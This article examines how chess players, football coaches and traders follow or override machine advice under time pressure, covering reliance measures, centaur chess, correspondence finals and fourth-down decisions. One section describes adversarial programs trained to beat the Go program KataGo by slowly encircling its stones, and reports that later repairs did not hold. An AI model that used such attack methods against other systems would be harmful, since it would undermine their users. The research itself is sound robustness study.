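# Following or overruling AI advice against the clock: evidence from chess, sport and trading

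## What real-time AI advice is, and the ways of trusting it wrongly

Real-time AI advice is a recommendation that a machine gives to someone, such as a chess player, football coach or trader, who must act before time runs out and is free to reject the advice. The advice is often better than the person's own judgment, but it is sometimes wrong, and the person rarely has time to work out whether it is right.

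*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) gives an example from chess. Black can move a knight to the square b4 or capture on b2 with the queen. A chess engine, which is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves, takes 3.87 seconds to rank the knight move higher. Black captured on b2, which the engine rated about a fifth of a pawn worse. Black had no engine during the game; the researchers ran it afterwards. If Black had seen the recommendation, the choice would have been between a capture that looked good and a quiet knight move whose benefit might lie many moves ahead. Looking for that benefit would have used up time on Black's own clock.

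### What the machine puts out, and how long the person has

A chess engine builds a tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and works backwards, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. This produces a best move and an evaluation, traditionally measured in pawns. An evaluation of +1.00 means White stands as well as if White were a pawn ahead. In the example, the evaluation was +0.95 after the knight move and +1.14 after the capture, so Black lost 0.19.

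The developers of Stockfish, a leading free engine, have since tied the number to results. An evaluation of +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. They derived these odds from games that Stockfish played against itself, and the odds are different in games between people. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) loosely equates an advantage of 0.7 with a 60% chance of winning and one of 2.4 with 80%. An evaluation also depends on the player finding all the strong moves that have to follow, and *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that it often has little practical value for human players for this reason. The engine's best move can be a poor choice for a person who must play the next ten moves alone.

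Chess also has a common measure of strength, the Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5. In the table published by FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player rated 200 points above the opponent is expected to score 0.76 per game on average, and one rated 400 points above, 0.92. Beyond 735 points, the expected score is 1.00. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. The constant is 10 for players who have reached 2400, so beating someone rated 200 points lower raises their rating by 2.4 points.

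The highest-rated human in March 2026 was Magnus Carlsen at 2840, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). Engines are far stronger, but nobody can say exactly by how much. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) put Stockfish at about 3544 when Carlsen was at 2856, a gap at which the table predicts a score of 0.99. The Stockfish developers distrust such comparisons because ratings are meaningful only within a pool of opponents who play each other. A human would have to draw and win at least a few games against the engine before anyone could place it on the human scale.

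The time available varies a great deal even within chess. For a game to count towards ratings, FIDE requires at least 120 minutes per player for 60 moves if either player is rated 2400 or more, which is two minutes a move. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) describes rapid games as allowing around 10 to 25 minutes for the whole game and blitz games 3 to 5 minutes, which for blitz is three to five seconds a move over 60 moves.

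In American football, the machine's output is usually a win probability, a model's estimate of the chance of winning given the score, field position and time left. Comparing that number across the available choices produces a recommendation, most famously on fourth down, when the coach must decide whether to kick the ball or try to keep possession. The coach has well under a minute, and other advice competes with the model's for attention. *‘It Is F---ing Chaos’* (Breer, 2026) surveys current and former head coaches about what they hear in their headsets as the clock runs.

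A trader may see a signal, which is a forecast that a price will rise or fall, or may hand an order to an execution algorithm, a program that splits the order into pieces and chooses when to trade each one. The fastest trading is too fast for a person to make the decisions. When a person does decide, they have between seconds and hours to do so, and they must stay within limits the firm has set beforehand.

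The three settings differ most in how soon anyone learns who was right. A chess player can check every move with an engine within minutes of finishing the game. A football coach sees the result of a play at once, but one failure proves very little about the advice, since even a good choice may work only 60% of the time. A trader has a similar problem, and prices also move for reasons unrelated to the signal.

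### Why the best evidence comes from chess

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, observe that few fields combine formal rules, mature human expertise, machines stronger than any human, and decisions whose quality an outsider can check. The last of these matters most here. In football, the obvious way to judge a coach's decision is with a win-probability model, but the advice may well have come from the same kind of model, and a flaw in it would then distort both the advice and the assessment of the decision. A chess researcher can give the engine that evaluates the moves more time or check it against another. Strittmatter and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second engine that has a different style of play and found similar patterns. They point out that no engine can identify the perfect move in most positions, though its evaluations are much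 better than any human's.

In ordinary chess, FIDE's Article 11 bars players from using any source of advice during a game, and a player found carrying an unapproved electronic device loses. Tournament records therefore show how well people choose alone. Evidence of how they treat a machine's advice has to come from experiments and from the few events that allow engines, such as centaur chess, in which a human and an engine play as one team.

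The experiments vary in how closely they resemble real play. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, had about 300 players from 55 countries play full games, some with engine help at critical moments and some without. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), 21 members of a chess club each shared a full game with an AI teammate of modest strength. Bouacida and colleagues tested human advice instead. They gave 102 tournament players in Lebanon eight minutes to evaluate ten positions, showed them another player's answers, and allowed four minutes for changes. The study is still useful here because the players knew the subject and had 24 seconds per position to reconsider. The literature is thin. Of the 84 recent studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, only seven tested whether human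 and machine together do better than either alone.

### A hundred decisions

Deference means acting on the machine's recommendation in place of one's own judgement, and an override means rejecting the recommendation and doing something else. Neither word implies a mistake. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, while under-reliance means rejecting right advice and doing worse as a result. Rejecting right advice is not under-reliance if the alternative is just as good, as when a chess position offers two equally good moves.

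Suppose a model advises three coaches on the same 100 decisions, each a choice between two options, and is right on 80 of them. Each coach follows the advice 70 times, and the third chooses which 70 by drawing lots.

| | Right advice followed | Right advice overridden (under-reliance) | Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
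| Coach A | 68 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 86 |
| Coach B | 52 | 28 | 18 | 2 | 54 |
| Coach C (by lot) | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 62 |

An owner who looked only at how often the coaches follow the model would see no difference between them. Yet Coach A makes more correct decisions than the model's 80, while Coach B makes fewer than choosing at random would produce. When the rate of following is fixed, each piece of right advice followed in place of a wrong one adds two correct decisions, because it removes one error of each kind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) accordingly treats appropriate reliance as the skill of telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference.

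Overriding the AI is riskier in chess than the table suggests. The table covers decisions with only two options, where rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. A chess player usually has thirty or so legal moves, and can be right to distrust the engine's choice but still replace it with something worse. If Coach A had found the right alternative in only half of those 18 cases, the total would have been 77, and following the model every time would have been better.

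The table also doesn't show what each coach would have done without the model. Some of the 70 cases are agreement rather than deference. Laboratory studies deal with this by recording people's answers before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one, which isolates the harm done by the advice. That definition is narrower than the one above, and hard to apply on a touchline, where nobody writes down a first answer. A common laboratory measure is the share of people who switch to the advice, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that such figures show how much people rely on a machine and don't show whether they should have.

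### The opponent, the clock and the blame

In many fields, rejecting a correct recommendation does limited damage. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that a community health worker who dismisses a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, so the chatbot has at worst added nothing, whereas acting on a wrong answer may mean a wrong dose. In a contest such as chess, under-reliance can do as much damage as over-reliance, because one player's loss is the other's gain and a competent opponent will look for the mistake.

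Checking the advice also takes time, which leaves less for later decisions. An engine examines millions of positions a second, so a player cannot repeat its work and can at best follow one or two lines to see whether the move makes sense. Strittmatter and colleagues studied the effect of having less time in more than 100,000 moves by professionals, comparing each move with the choice of an engine restricted to roughly the players' own strength. With an hour less on the clock, the share of moves worse than the engine's was 2.5 percentage points higher, and the share of better moves was 3.9 points lower. Time pressure harms play most in complex positions, according to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, and players short of time tend to steer towards safer ones.

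In the same professional games, quicker moves were better on average, probably because experienced players move fast when they recognise what a position needs. A player who thinks for a long time about a recommendation may be checking it carefully or may be unsure what to do.

Coaches also have to answer publicly for the result. In November 2026 the Jacksonville Jaguars lost to the New York Giants after their coach, Liam Coen, chose to kick a field goal with 3:43 to play. Florio's (2026) headline was *Making sense of Liam Coen's nonsensical decision*. A week later Kevin O'Connell of the Minnesota Vikings drew criticism for a fourth-down decision that Forness (2026) defended in *Minnesota Vikings' key decision sparked controversy, but it was the right call*. A coach who expects criticism even for a correct decision has a reason to prefer the choice that is easiest to explain afterwards, whatever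 the model recommends.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two older findings seem to conflict. In the 1990s psychologists studying cockpit automation, including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, described automation bias, in which people with an automated aid stop checking things for themselves. In simulated flights, participants missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its wrong prompts even when other instruments contradicted them. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described something like the reverse, which they named algorithm aversion. People who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even after seeing it outperform a human.

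The two findings concern different columns of the table. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice, and algorithm aversion leads them to override right advice. Coach B often does both. The causes also differ. People over-rely on the machine when they fail to notice its errors, while under-reliance, as the health-chatbot paper argues, has more to do with their trust in their own expertise.

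The same people can under-rely on good advice and over-rely on bad advice. Bouacida and colleagues told some of their players who the adviser was. When these players disagreed with a master who was right on 75% of positions, about half kept their own answer. When they disagreed with a casual player who was right on 15%, between 9.5% and 14% adopted his answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with two AI advisers, found that strong teams tended to under-rely on the advice and weak teams to over-rely on it. When one adviser endorsed a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team rejected the correct advice 64.5% of the time, making both errors in a single decision.

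The effect of a general warning to trust the machine less, or more, therefore depends on how often the machine is right. Coach C, who cannot tell good advice from bad, makes six fewer correct decisions for every ten fewer recommendations he follows, because most of those recommendations were right. If the model had been right on only 20 of the 100, following ten fewer would have given him six more correct decisions.

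## Comparing the human, the machine and the two together

Anyone deciding how far to follow a machine needs three scores on the same set of decisions: the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. People often compare only the person's scores with and without the machine's help. That comparison shows whether the machine helped the person, but not whether the machine would have done as well or better with nobody to overrule it.

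Ciancarini and Pareschi express the difference in two formulas, where P(H) is the human's performance, P(A) is the machine's, and P(H+A) is the performance of the two together.

Augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

Synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is the pair's gain over the person alone, and synergy is its gain over whichever of the two does better alone. Coach C, who drew lots to decide when to follow the model, made 62 correct decisions out of 100. Suppose he would have made 55 without it. The augmentation is then 7, but the model alone would have made 80, so the synergy is −18 and the owner would do better to let the model decide alone.

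The human, the machine and the two together have to be scored on the same decisions. A coach who consults the model only on the hardest calls will probably have a worse record with it than without it, however good the advice. The machine's score is usually the easiest to get, since it takes little more than a log of every recommendation, including those nobody followed, and a way to grade them. To get the human's score, the person has to either make some decisions without the machine or write down an answer before seeing its advice.

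Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments of this kind, from many fields, in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was the stronger of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. An average over so many tasks may not hold for any one of them. Chess has its own record, which covers the years when the machine went from a useful partner to a far stronger one.

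### From León to the freestyle tournaments

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he tried playing with a computer as his partner, a format he called advanced chess. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he hoped the partnership would produce better chess than anyone had ever played.

Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria at León in Spain, with 60 minutes per player. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, the players could search a database of past games in the third and fourth games only, and used analysis engines in the others. Each player won two games and the other two were drawn, as The Independent's *Chess* column reported. Kasparov had beaten Topalov easily without computers shortly before,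 so the engines seem to have removed much of the difference between them. Polhill (1998), in *Chess*, thought the exercise was futile. He thought the only decent game was the five-minute play-off, which Kasparov won and in which neither man had time to use his laptop.

Both players had a computer at León, so the match could not show whether a human with a computer was stronger than a computer alone. Eight online freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 came closer to testing this, because entrants could compete as a human, a program or a centaur (a human and a program together). *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, even though programs were by then stronger than any human.

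ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two versions of Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, went out before the quarter-finals of the first tournament, the famous one. With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess-playing entity on the planet. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with national ratings of 1685 and 1398. They had used three computers and beaten teams of strong grandmasters.

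Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process for working with their machines could beat both a powerful computer alone and a strong player with a worse process. He may be right, but one knockout event is little evidence, because the winners differed from their opponents in several ways and nobody replayed the event with the grandmasters using the amateurs' methods.

The humans did less well in the sixth tournament, in 2007. It had 112 entrants, and a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in the qualifying stage (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but it finished only sixth in the final. The winner was Vasik Rajlich, playing with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Rajlich was also the programmer of Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the day, so his knowledge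 of the machine may have helped him as much as his knowledge of chess.

First places are a noisy measure. If most of the serious entrants are centaurs, a centaur will usually win even if the average centaur is no better than a good engine. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess decisions, examined the moves instead. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he ran a later engine, Stockfish 4, over the games and scored each entrant in three ways: how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, how much their moves lost on average by Stockfish's evaluation, and that same loss adjusted for how lopsided the position already was.

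Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. If the two groups were equally good, each should have taken about half of the top places. Ranked by matching moves, the freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by either measure of average loss, they took slightly less than half.

These results are compatible, because matching counts every departure from Stockfish equally, while the average loss depends on how bad each departure was. A team could choose the best move more often than a computer and still have as high an average loss because of a few serious mistakes. The computers that did best on average loss also had more time. They played test matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle teams had between 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move and 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Regan's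 own engine rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, less than the players had, though he argues that this is enough to rank overall quality. On this evidence, the centaurs of 2005–2008 were at least competitive with the best computers and perhaps somewhat better for the time they had, but this is a smaller advantage than Kasparov's claim requires.

### Correspondence chess, where the draws took over

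Correspondence chess involves little time pressure, so players have time to improve on an engine's choice, if a person can do so at all. They send each other moves over months or years, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. In the 32nd world championship final, each player had 50 days for every ten moves, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*.

The share of drawn games in the finals has risen steeply. The figures up to the 32nd final come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), and the latest come from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

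| World final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74.3% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 92.6% |

The 32nd final had 119 draws in 136 games, and even the 17 wins overstate how often one player beat another in normal play. One player lost 13 of his 16 games, and The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) judged that he had forfeited nearly all of his games, since they stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions. The other 120 games produced four wins, and the magazine counts only one of them as ordinary. The champion, Jon Edwards of the United States, won two games and drew 14. One win came against the player who was forfeiting, and the other followed an opponent's clerical error in entering a move.

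Nobody won a game through play in the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) reports 126 draws and ten wins, all resulting from the death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 qualified people willing to play. By late August 2026 it was 54% complete, and every finished game was a draw (Tani, 2026).

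In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) says that the new opening ideas and long manoeuvres in his most recent games came from him, with a computer checking them. He therefore does not accept that the best computers simply prevailed. He also says that engines still fall short at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards describes an older game in which a published book and the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have left White a pawn ahead in the endgame. Edwards saw that Black could then set up a blockade and draw, so he moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame, and won. The engines had missed this because they didn't search far enough ahead.

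By contrast, his example from the 32nd final, against Sergey Osipov, ended in a draw. Edwards planned to provoke a series of pawn advances that would weaken Black's position, and he needed 37 moves to bring about one of them. He believed he could force the next, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules of chess allow a draw after 50. He tried another route, but by his own account the manoeuvring gave him a better position and not a win. Edwards thinks that such manoeuvring may be the main hope left for human players since engines adopted neural networks.

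The human may still add something even though the games are drawn. Most experts believe that chess ends in a draw if both sides play well enough, so once both teams are close to that level, an improvement by either has no effect on the result. Correspondence finals also include no engines playing alone, so there is no score for the machine by itself. The finals do show that differences between the people no longer decide games when the players are among the best in the world at correspondence chess and have weeks to think. A fairer test would enter unassisted engines alongside the teams and start from unbalanced positions, as the main engine championship already does to avoid too many draws.

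### Which human skills predicted results

Tournament results should show which differences between people, if any, mattered in centaur teams. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed 112 players through three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. Players competed alone in conventional games and could consult an engine at any time in centaur games. In engine games, the program made every move, and people only chose the program and adjusted its settings beforehand.

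In conventional chess, a player rated about 183 points higher (one standard deviation in this group) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In 905 centaur games this effect almost disappeared. Engine strength didn't predict results either, probably because everyone could get a good engine for little or nothing. Players made moves much worse than the best available about a sixth as often as in conventional games, and the share of draws rose from 39% to 54%.

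A player's earlier record in centaur chess predicted their centaur results. A record one standard deviation better went with a 7.6-point higher chance of winning. Players who had used more engines also lost less often. Skill at ordinary chess had no detectable relation to skill as a centaur. The researchers found background information on 12 of the 20 winners of centaur and engine tournaments, and ten of those had studied computing or data science. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1994.

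Predicting centaur results from earlier centaur results is partly circular. Krakowski and colleagues tried to address this by controlling for experience and by using the number of engines tried as a separate measure, and both checks supported the finding. But neither check shows what the good centaurs were doing. The researchers could not find a single explanation of how people add value in engine chess, perhaps because players keep their settings secret. Their tables also compare centaurs with other centaurs. Someone who runs an engine better than other people do may still do no better than an engine left at sensible settings, and only the machine's score when playing alone would settle that.

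The finding supports Kasparov's emphasis on process, at least for the period up to 2017. It gives experts little reason to expect that their superior knowledge of the game will improve a machine's recommendations, because the people with that knowledge did no better.

### A simulated team with the choice isolated

A real centaur does several jobs at once, such as proposing moves, configuring the engine and deciding whose move to play. Shoresh and Loewenstein isolated the last of these in a simulation. They replaced the human with Maia, a neural network trained only on human games, at a level of about 1900, and paired it with Leela, a network trained only by playing itself. Neither looked ahead. In each position, both networks proposed a move. If they proposed the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a third component, the manager, chose between the two.

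The team played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish. The first experiment used a version of Leela about as strong as Maia.

| Who plays or chooses | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, expert manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team, trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team, oracle manager | 0.80 |

A manager that chose at random scored between the two players, so having two opinions did not help by itself. The expert manager, another version of Stockfish, evaluated both moves and chose the better one. This produced synergy, with a score about 0.08 above Maia's at the shallowest search. Making the expert much stronger hardly helped. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent by playing its own moves, but when it could only choose between Maia's and Leela's moves, it gained at most 0.10 over Maia.

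This is probably because the expert evaluated each move as though an expert would play the rest of the game. It sometimes chose moves that led to positions that were excellent for Stockfish but too difficult for the two weaker players who had to continue.

The trained manager received the position but neither of the proposed moves, and it learned from the results of many games which partner to choose in which kind of position. It did better than the expert with far less chess knowledge. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a simple rule behind its choices and didn't find one. A manager based on a simple weighted sum of familiar features, such as the number of pieces, the pawn structure and the freedom of the king, always chose the same partner. A deeper network using the same features scored 0.47. Some of the advantage therefore came from combinations of familiar features, but not in a form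 that a player could memorise and apply at the board.

The network did need some knowledge of chess, however. Once trained, it gave more weight to pieces under attack than to others, though nobody had shown it how the pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a human with no knowledge of the game would probably fail as a centaur, which weakens the more extreme interpretations of the amateurs' victory in 2005.

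The oracle could see how both partners and the opponent would respond to each move, which no real adviser can. Its score of 0.80 suggests that the better of the two moves was often available, but it is a doubtful measure of what the human-like partner contributed, because anyone who knew the opponent's replies in advance would also gain from choosing between two moves by the same engine.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and gave it stronger and stronger partners, with stronger opponents to match. The expert and the trained manager both still beat Leela alone at the first step, but neither did at the next two. The oracle continued to gain, though it rarely chose Maia's move. As the machine improves, the human's useful contributions become few but valuable, and hard to distinguish from the human's many mistakes.

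No humans took part in this study, and unlike real centaurs, the partners could not discuss a move or plan together. But the manager's job resembles that of a coach or trader who sees a recommendation, has a different idea, and must choose between them quickly.

### Whether the human contribution ended or moved

The same human, with the same judgement, can help a weaker machine and harm a stronger one. Suppose a coach choosing between two options catches half of a model's wrong recommendations and mistakenly rejects one in twenty of its right ones. If the model is right 80 times in 100, he corrects ten errors and introduces four, leaving 86 right decisions. If a better model is right 98 times in 100, he corrects one error and introduces about five, leaving about 94. He breaks even when the model is right about 91 times in 100, assuming that its remaining errors are no easier to spot. In chess,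 the break-even accuracy would be lower, because rejecting a bad move does not supply a good one.

Ciancarini and Pareschi call this kind of threshold a complementarity boundary and expect it to shift as machines improve. Beyond it, a person who intervenes in individual moves has many more chances to spoil a good choice than to repair a bad one. On the most pessimistic reading of the correspondence results, chess passed this boundary some years ago and humans no longer contribute. One former player complains in *A Top Correspondence Player Reveals His Secrets* (2025) that he gave up because he was only watching his engine play his opponent's.

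Ciancarini and Pareschi favour a different reading, in which people now contribute by choosing and directing the machines rather than by choosing moves. The findings of Krakowski and colleagues fit this. So do Edwards's working methods, as the same blog post summarises them, because he directs the engine's search. He gives the engine as much memory and processing power as the computer allows, ignores positions it evaluates as exactly equal, and has it examine dozens of lines where it already finds a small advantage.

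Edwards's methods may have helped him reach the final, but the last two finals show little sign that those methods win games against others who work the same way. The evidence for the move to other tasks is stronger for the years before 2017 than for the years since. Even if the move did happen, most of those tasks are done hours or weeks before a decision. A coach with 30 seconds left cannot choose a better model or adjust its settings. The two readings therefore have nearly the same consequence for someone in that position. Once the machine is far stronger, the person needs a specific reason to reject a recommendation, not just a general sense of knowing the game.

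### The blind spot in Go

The best example of a specific reason to overrule a program comes from the board game Go, where programs overtook the top human players in 2016 and 2017. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They had trained a second program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, yet amateurs could easily beat it.

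It won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late, although a human player of moderate strength would have seen it. The method was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a leading program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

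KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. In 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the repairs stopped the original attack, but none withstood new attackers trained against them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same encirclement.

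Here a human working with a Go program could save the game by overriding it. The program's average strength does not show when to do so, since the error is almost certain in one type of position and very rare elsewhere. The best players in the world had studied such programs closely for years, but only a computer search aimed at the program found the weakness. A player who has learned about the ring can watch for it, but one who has only heard that the program has blind spots cannot tell which of its strange-looking moves are mistakes, and most of them will be good.

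Chess engines have weaknesses of this kind too, including blockades like the one Edwards recognised, where the engine's evaluation shows an advantage that neither side can use. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention work that improved results on such problems by combining several chess programs that play in different ways. A second program of a different design might catch some of the errors that a human partner would otherwise have to find, and could do so within the time on the clock.

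## Finding out whether good advice is being ignored

Weaknesses like KataGo's are rare, so most of the advice that people reject from a strong program will be right. Rejecting good advice is an easy mistake to miss, because nobody sees the game that would have followed if the player had accepted it. To measure under-reliance, an observer needs to know what the person first intended, what the adviser recommended, and which was better. The Lebanese experiment by Bouacida and colleagues recorded all three.

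### Keeping one's own answer

The adviser was a human master who was right on 75% of positions. The researchers used engine evaluations only to mark the answers. His rating of 2335 was higher than that of any of the 102 players, and those with ratings averaged 1490. The players had eight minutes to judge ten positions, choosing for each one from four evaluations that ranged from a large advantage for Black to a large advantage for White. They then saw the adviser's answers and had four more minutes to revise their own. One answer, picked at random at the end, earned the player $10 if it was right.

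| | Right before advice | Right after the master's advice | Right if they had followed the adviser whenever he was the better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated half | 41.2% | 50.8% | 72.8% |
| Lower-rated half | 32.9% | 42.5% | 72.5% |

Both halves gained 9.6 percentage points and missed out on another 22 to 30. Some players knew only that the adviser was equally likely to be the master or a casual player, so they had reason to hesitate. But those who knew he was the master still fell 21 to 28 points short. The lower-rated players in this group kept their own answer in 46.8% of disagreements with him, only slightly less often than the higher-rated players, who did so in 52.5%.

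This was a poor choice, because the published figures imply that when only one of the two was right, the master was right about five times as often as a higher-rated player and nearly eight times as often as a lower-rated one.

Several good reasons for rejecting advice don't apply here. The master had seen the same diagrams, so the players had no information that he lacked. They answered under a number instead of a name, so a wrong answer did their reputations little harm. Those who knew his rating had little reason to doubt that he was the stronger player.

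The remaining explanation is some kind of attachment to one's own answer, but the experiment does not identify its source. A questionnaire about the desire for control did not predict who would keep their answers. Bouacida and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a liking for autonomy, or the effort players had put into their first answer. If effort is the source, the procedure may be partly responsible, because a player who sees the advice first has no earlier answer to defend. Everyone had the same four minutes, so the results don't show whether more time would have helped.

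The experiment shows that competent people can reject advice they have good reason to accept, but it does not show how often they would reject advice from an engine. Players might accept more advice from an engine because they have long treated computer analysis as the gold standard, which is partly why the researchers avoided using it.

### The fourth-down decision

American football has a much larger record of decisions that go against a model's recommendation, made by professionals with a great deal at stake.

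A team with the ball has four plays, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more. On fourth down, the coach has three options. The team can punt, kicking the ball far downfield to the opponents. If it is close enough, it can try a field goal, a kick between the posts worth three points. Or it can "go for it" by running an ordinary play. If that play falls short, the opponents take over where it ended, usually much closer to scoring than they would have been after a punt. A touchdown, scored by carrying the ball over the opponents' goal line or catching it beyond the line, is usually worth seven points including the extra kick.

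Let W_kick be the team's chance of winning the game if it kicks, W_success its chance if it goes for it and gains the yards, and W_fail its chance if it falls short. If the play works with probability p, then:

W_go = p × W_success + (1 − p) × W_fail

Going for it is better when W_go is greater than W_kick. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even chance of success:

p* = (W_kick − W_fail) / (W_success − W_fail)

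Suppose W_kick is 0.50, W_fail is 0.44 and W_success is 0.60. W_fail is 0.06 below W_kick and 0.16 below W_success, so p* is 0.06/0.16, or 37.5%. A team that expects to succeed 45% of the time should go for it. If W_kick is 0.52 instead, that two-point change raises p* by 12.5 points to 50%, and the same team should kick.

Many real decisions are less finely balanced. Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, considers a team that needs one yard and is 35 to 40 yards from the opponents' goal line early in the game. He puts its chance of winning at about 51% if it punts, 57% if it tries for the yard and succeeds, and 47% if it tries and fails. Trying is therefore better than punting if the chance of success is above about 40%, and teams that tried gained the yard 64% of the time. Teams still kicked about half the time.

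### How often coaches kicked anyway

Romer studied the first quarters of 732 games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons, when the score and the clock have little effect on the choice. He estimated how many points a team could expect from having the ball at each place on the field, and used these values to compare kicking with going for it. Teams went for it too rarely for him to measure their success rate directly, so he estimated it from third-down plays.

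In one of Romer's cases, a team is two yards from a touchdown on fourth down. A field goal is almost certain to score three points. Trying for the touchdown has about a three-in-seven chance of scoring seven, so it also averages three points. But if the attempt fails, the opponents start two yards from their own goal line, a much worse position than they would have after a score and a kickoff. He calculated that the team needed only an 18% chance of success to justify the attempt. In his sample, teams faced this situation nine times and kicked every time.

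Over the whole field, teams kicked in 959 of the 1,068 cases where going for it was better on average, and went for it in only nine of the 1,604 where kicking was better. He estimated that this caution reduced a team's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points per game, equivalent to slightly more than one win every three seasons.

Romer had two possible explanations. Coaches might dislike gambles that can lower their chance of winning during the game, even when the gamble is a good one. Or they might simply want to win but rely on faulty intuition. He expected that if coaches disliked such gambles, their behaviour would stay the same, but if their intuition was faulty, better data and more computing power would gradually bring their decisions closer to the models' recommendations.

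Coaches have since become much more willing to go for it on fourth down. The NFL calls a recommendation to do so strong when its model estimates a gain of at least two percentage points in win probability. Teams went for it in 31% of those situations in 2017, 43% in 2018 and 53% in 2020. *Going for it on Fourth Down Becoming the New Norm* (NFL, 2020) describes a similar rise in short-yardage attempts, which in 2019 reached their highest rate in at least two decades.

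The change fits Romer's faulty-intuition explanation, but it could have other causes. The rise after 2017 came after the Philadelphia Eagles won the championship. That season their coach, Doug Pederson, had followed strong recommendations to go for it far more often than any other coach. After that, a coach who failed could point to a champion who had taken the same risks. Teams were also hiring analysts, and John Harbaugh's rate at the Baltimore Ravens rose from 52% in 2016 to 75% in 2019 and 2020 as the club invested in analytics. Coaches may have learned from the models, or the models may have made an aggressive choice easier to defend.

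NFL teams averaged a record 30.75 fourth-down attempts each in 2025, up from 16.72 ten years earlier, according to PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*. But attempts are a poor measure of whether coaches follow good advice, because a team that often faces long distances should kick more. From 2021 to 2025 the Seattle Seahawks made only 90 attempts, the fewest in the league, while the Cleveland Browns made 187, yet their decisions matched PFF's model almost equally often, 79.8% and 79.4% of the time.

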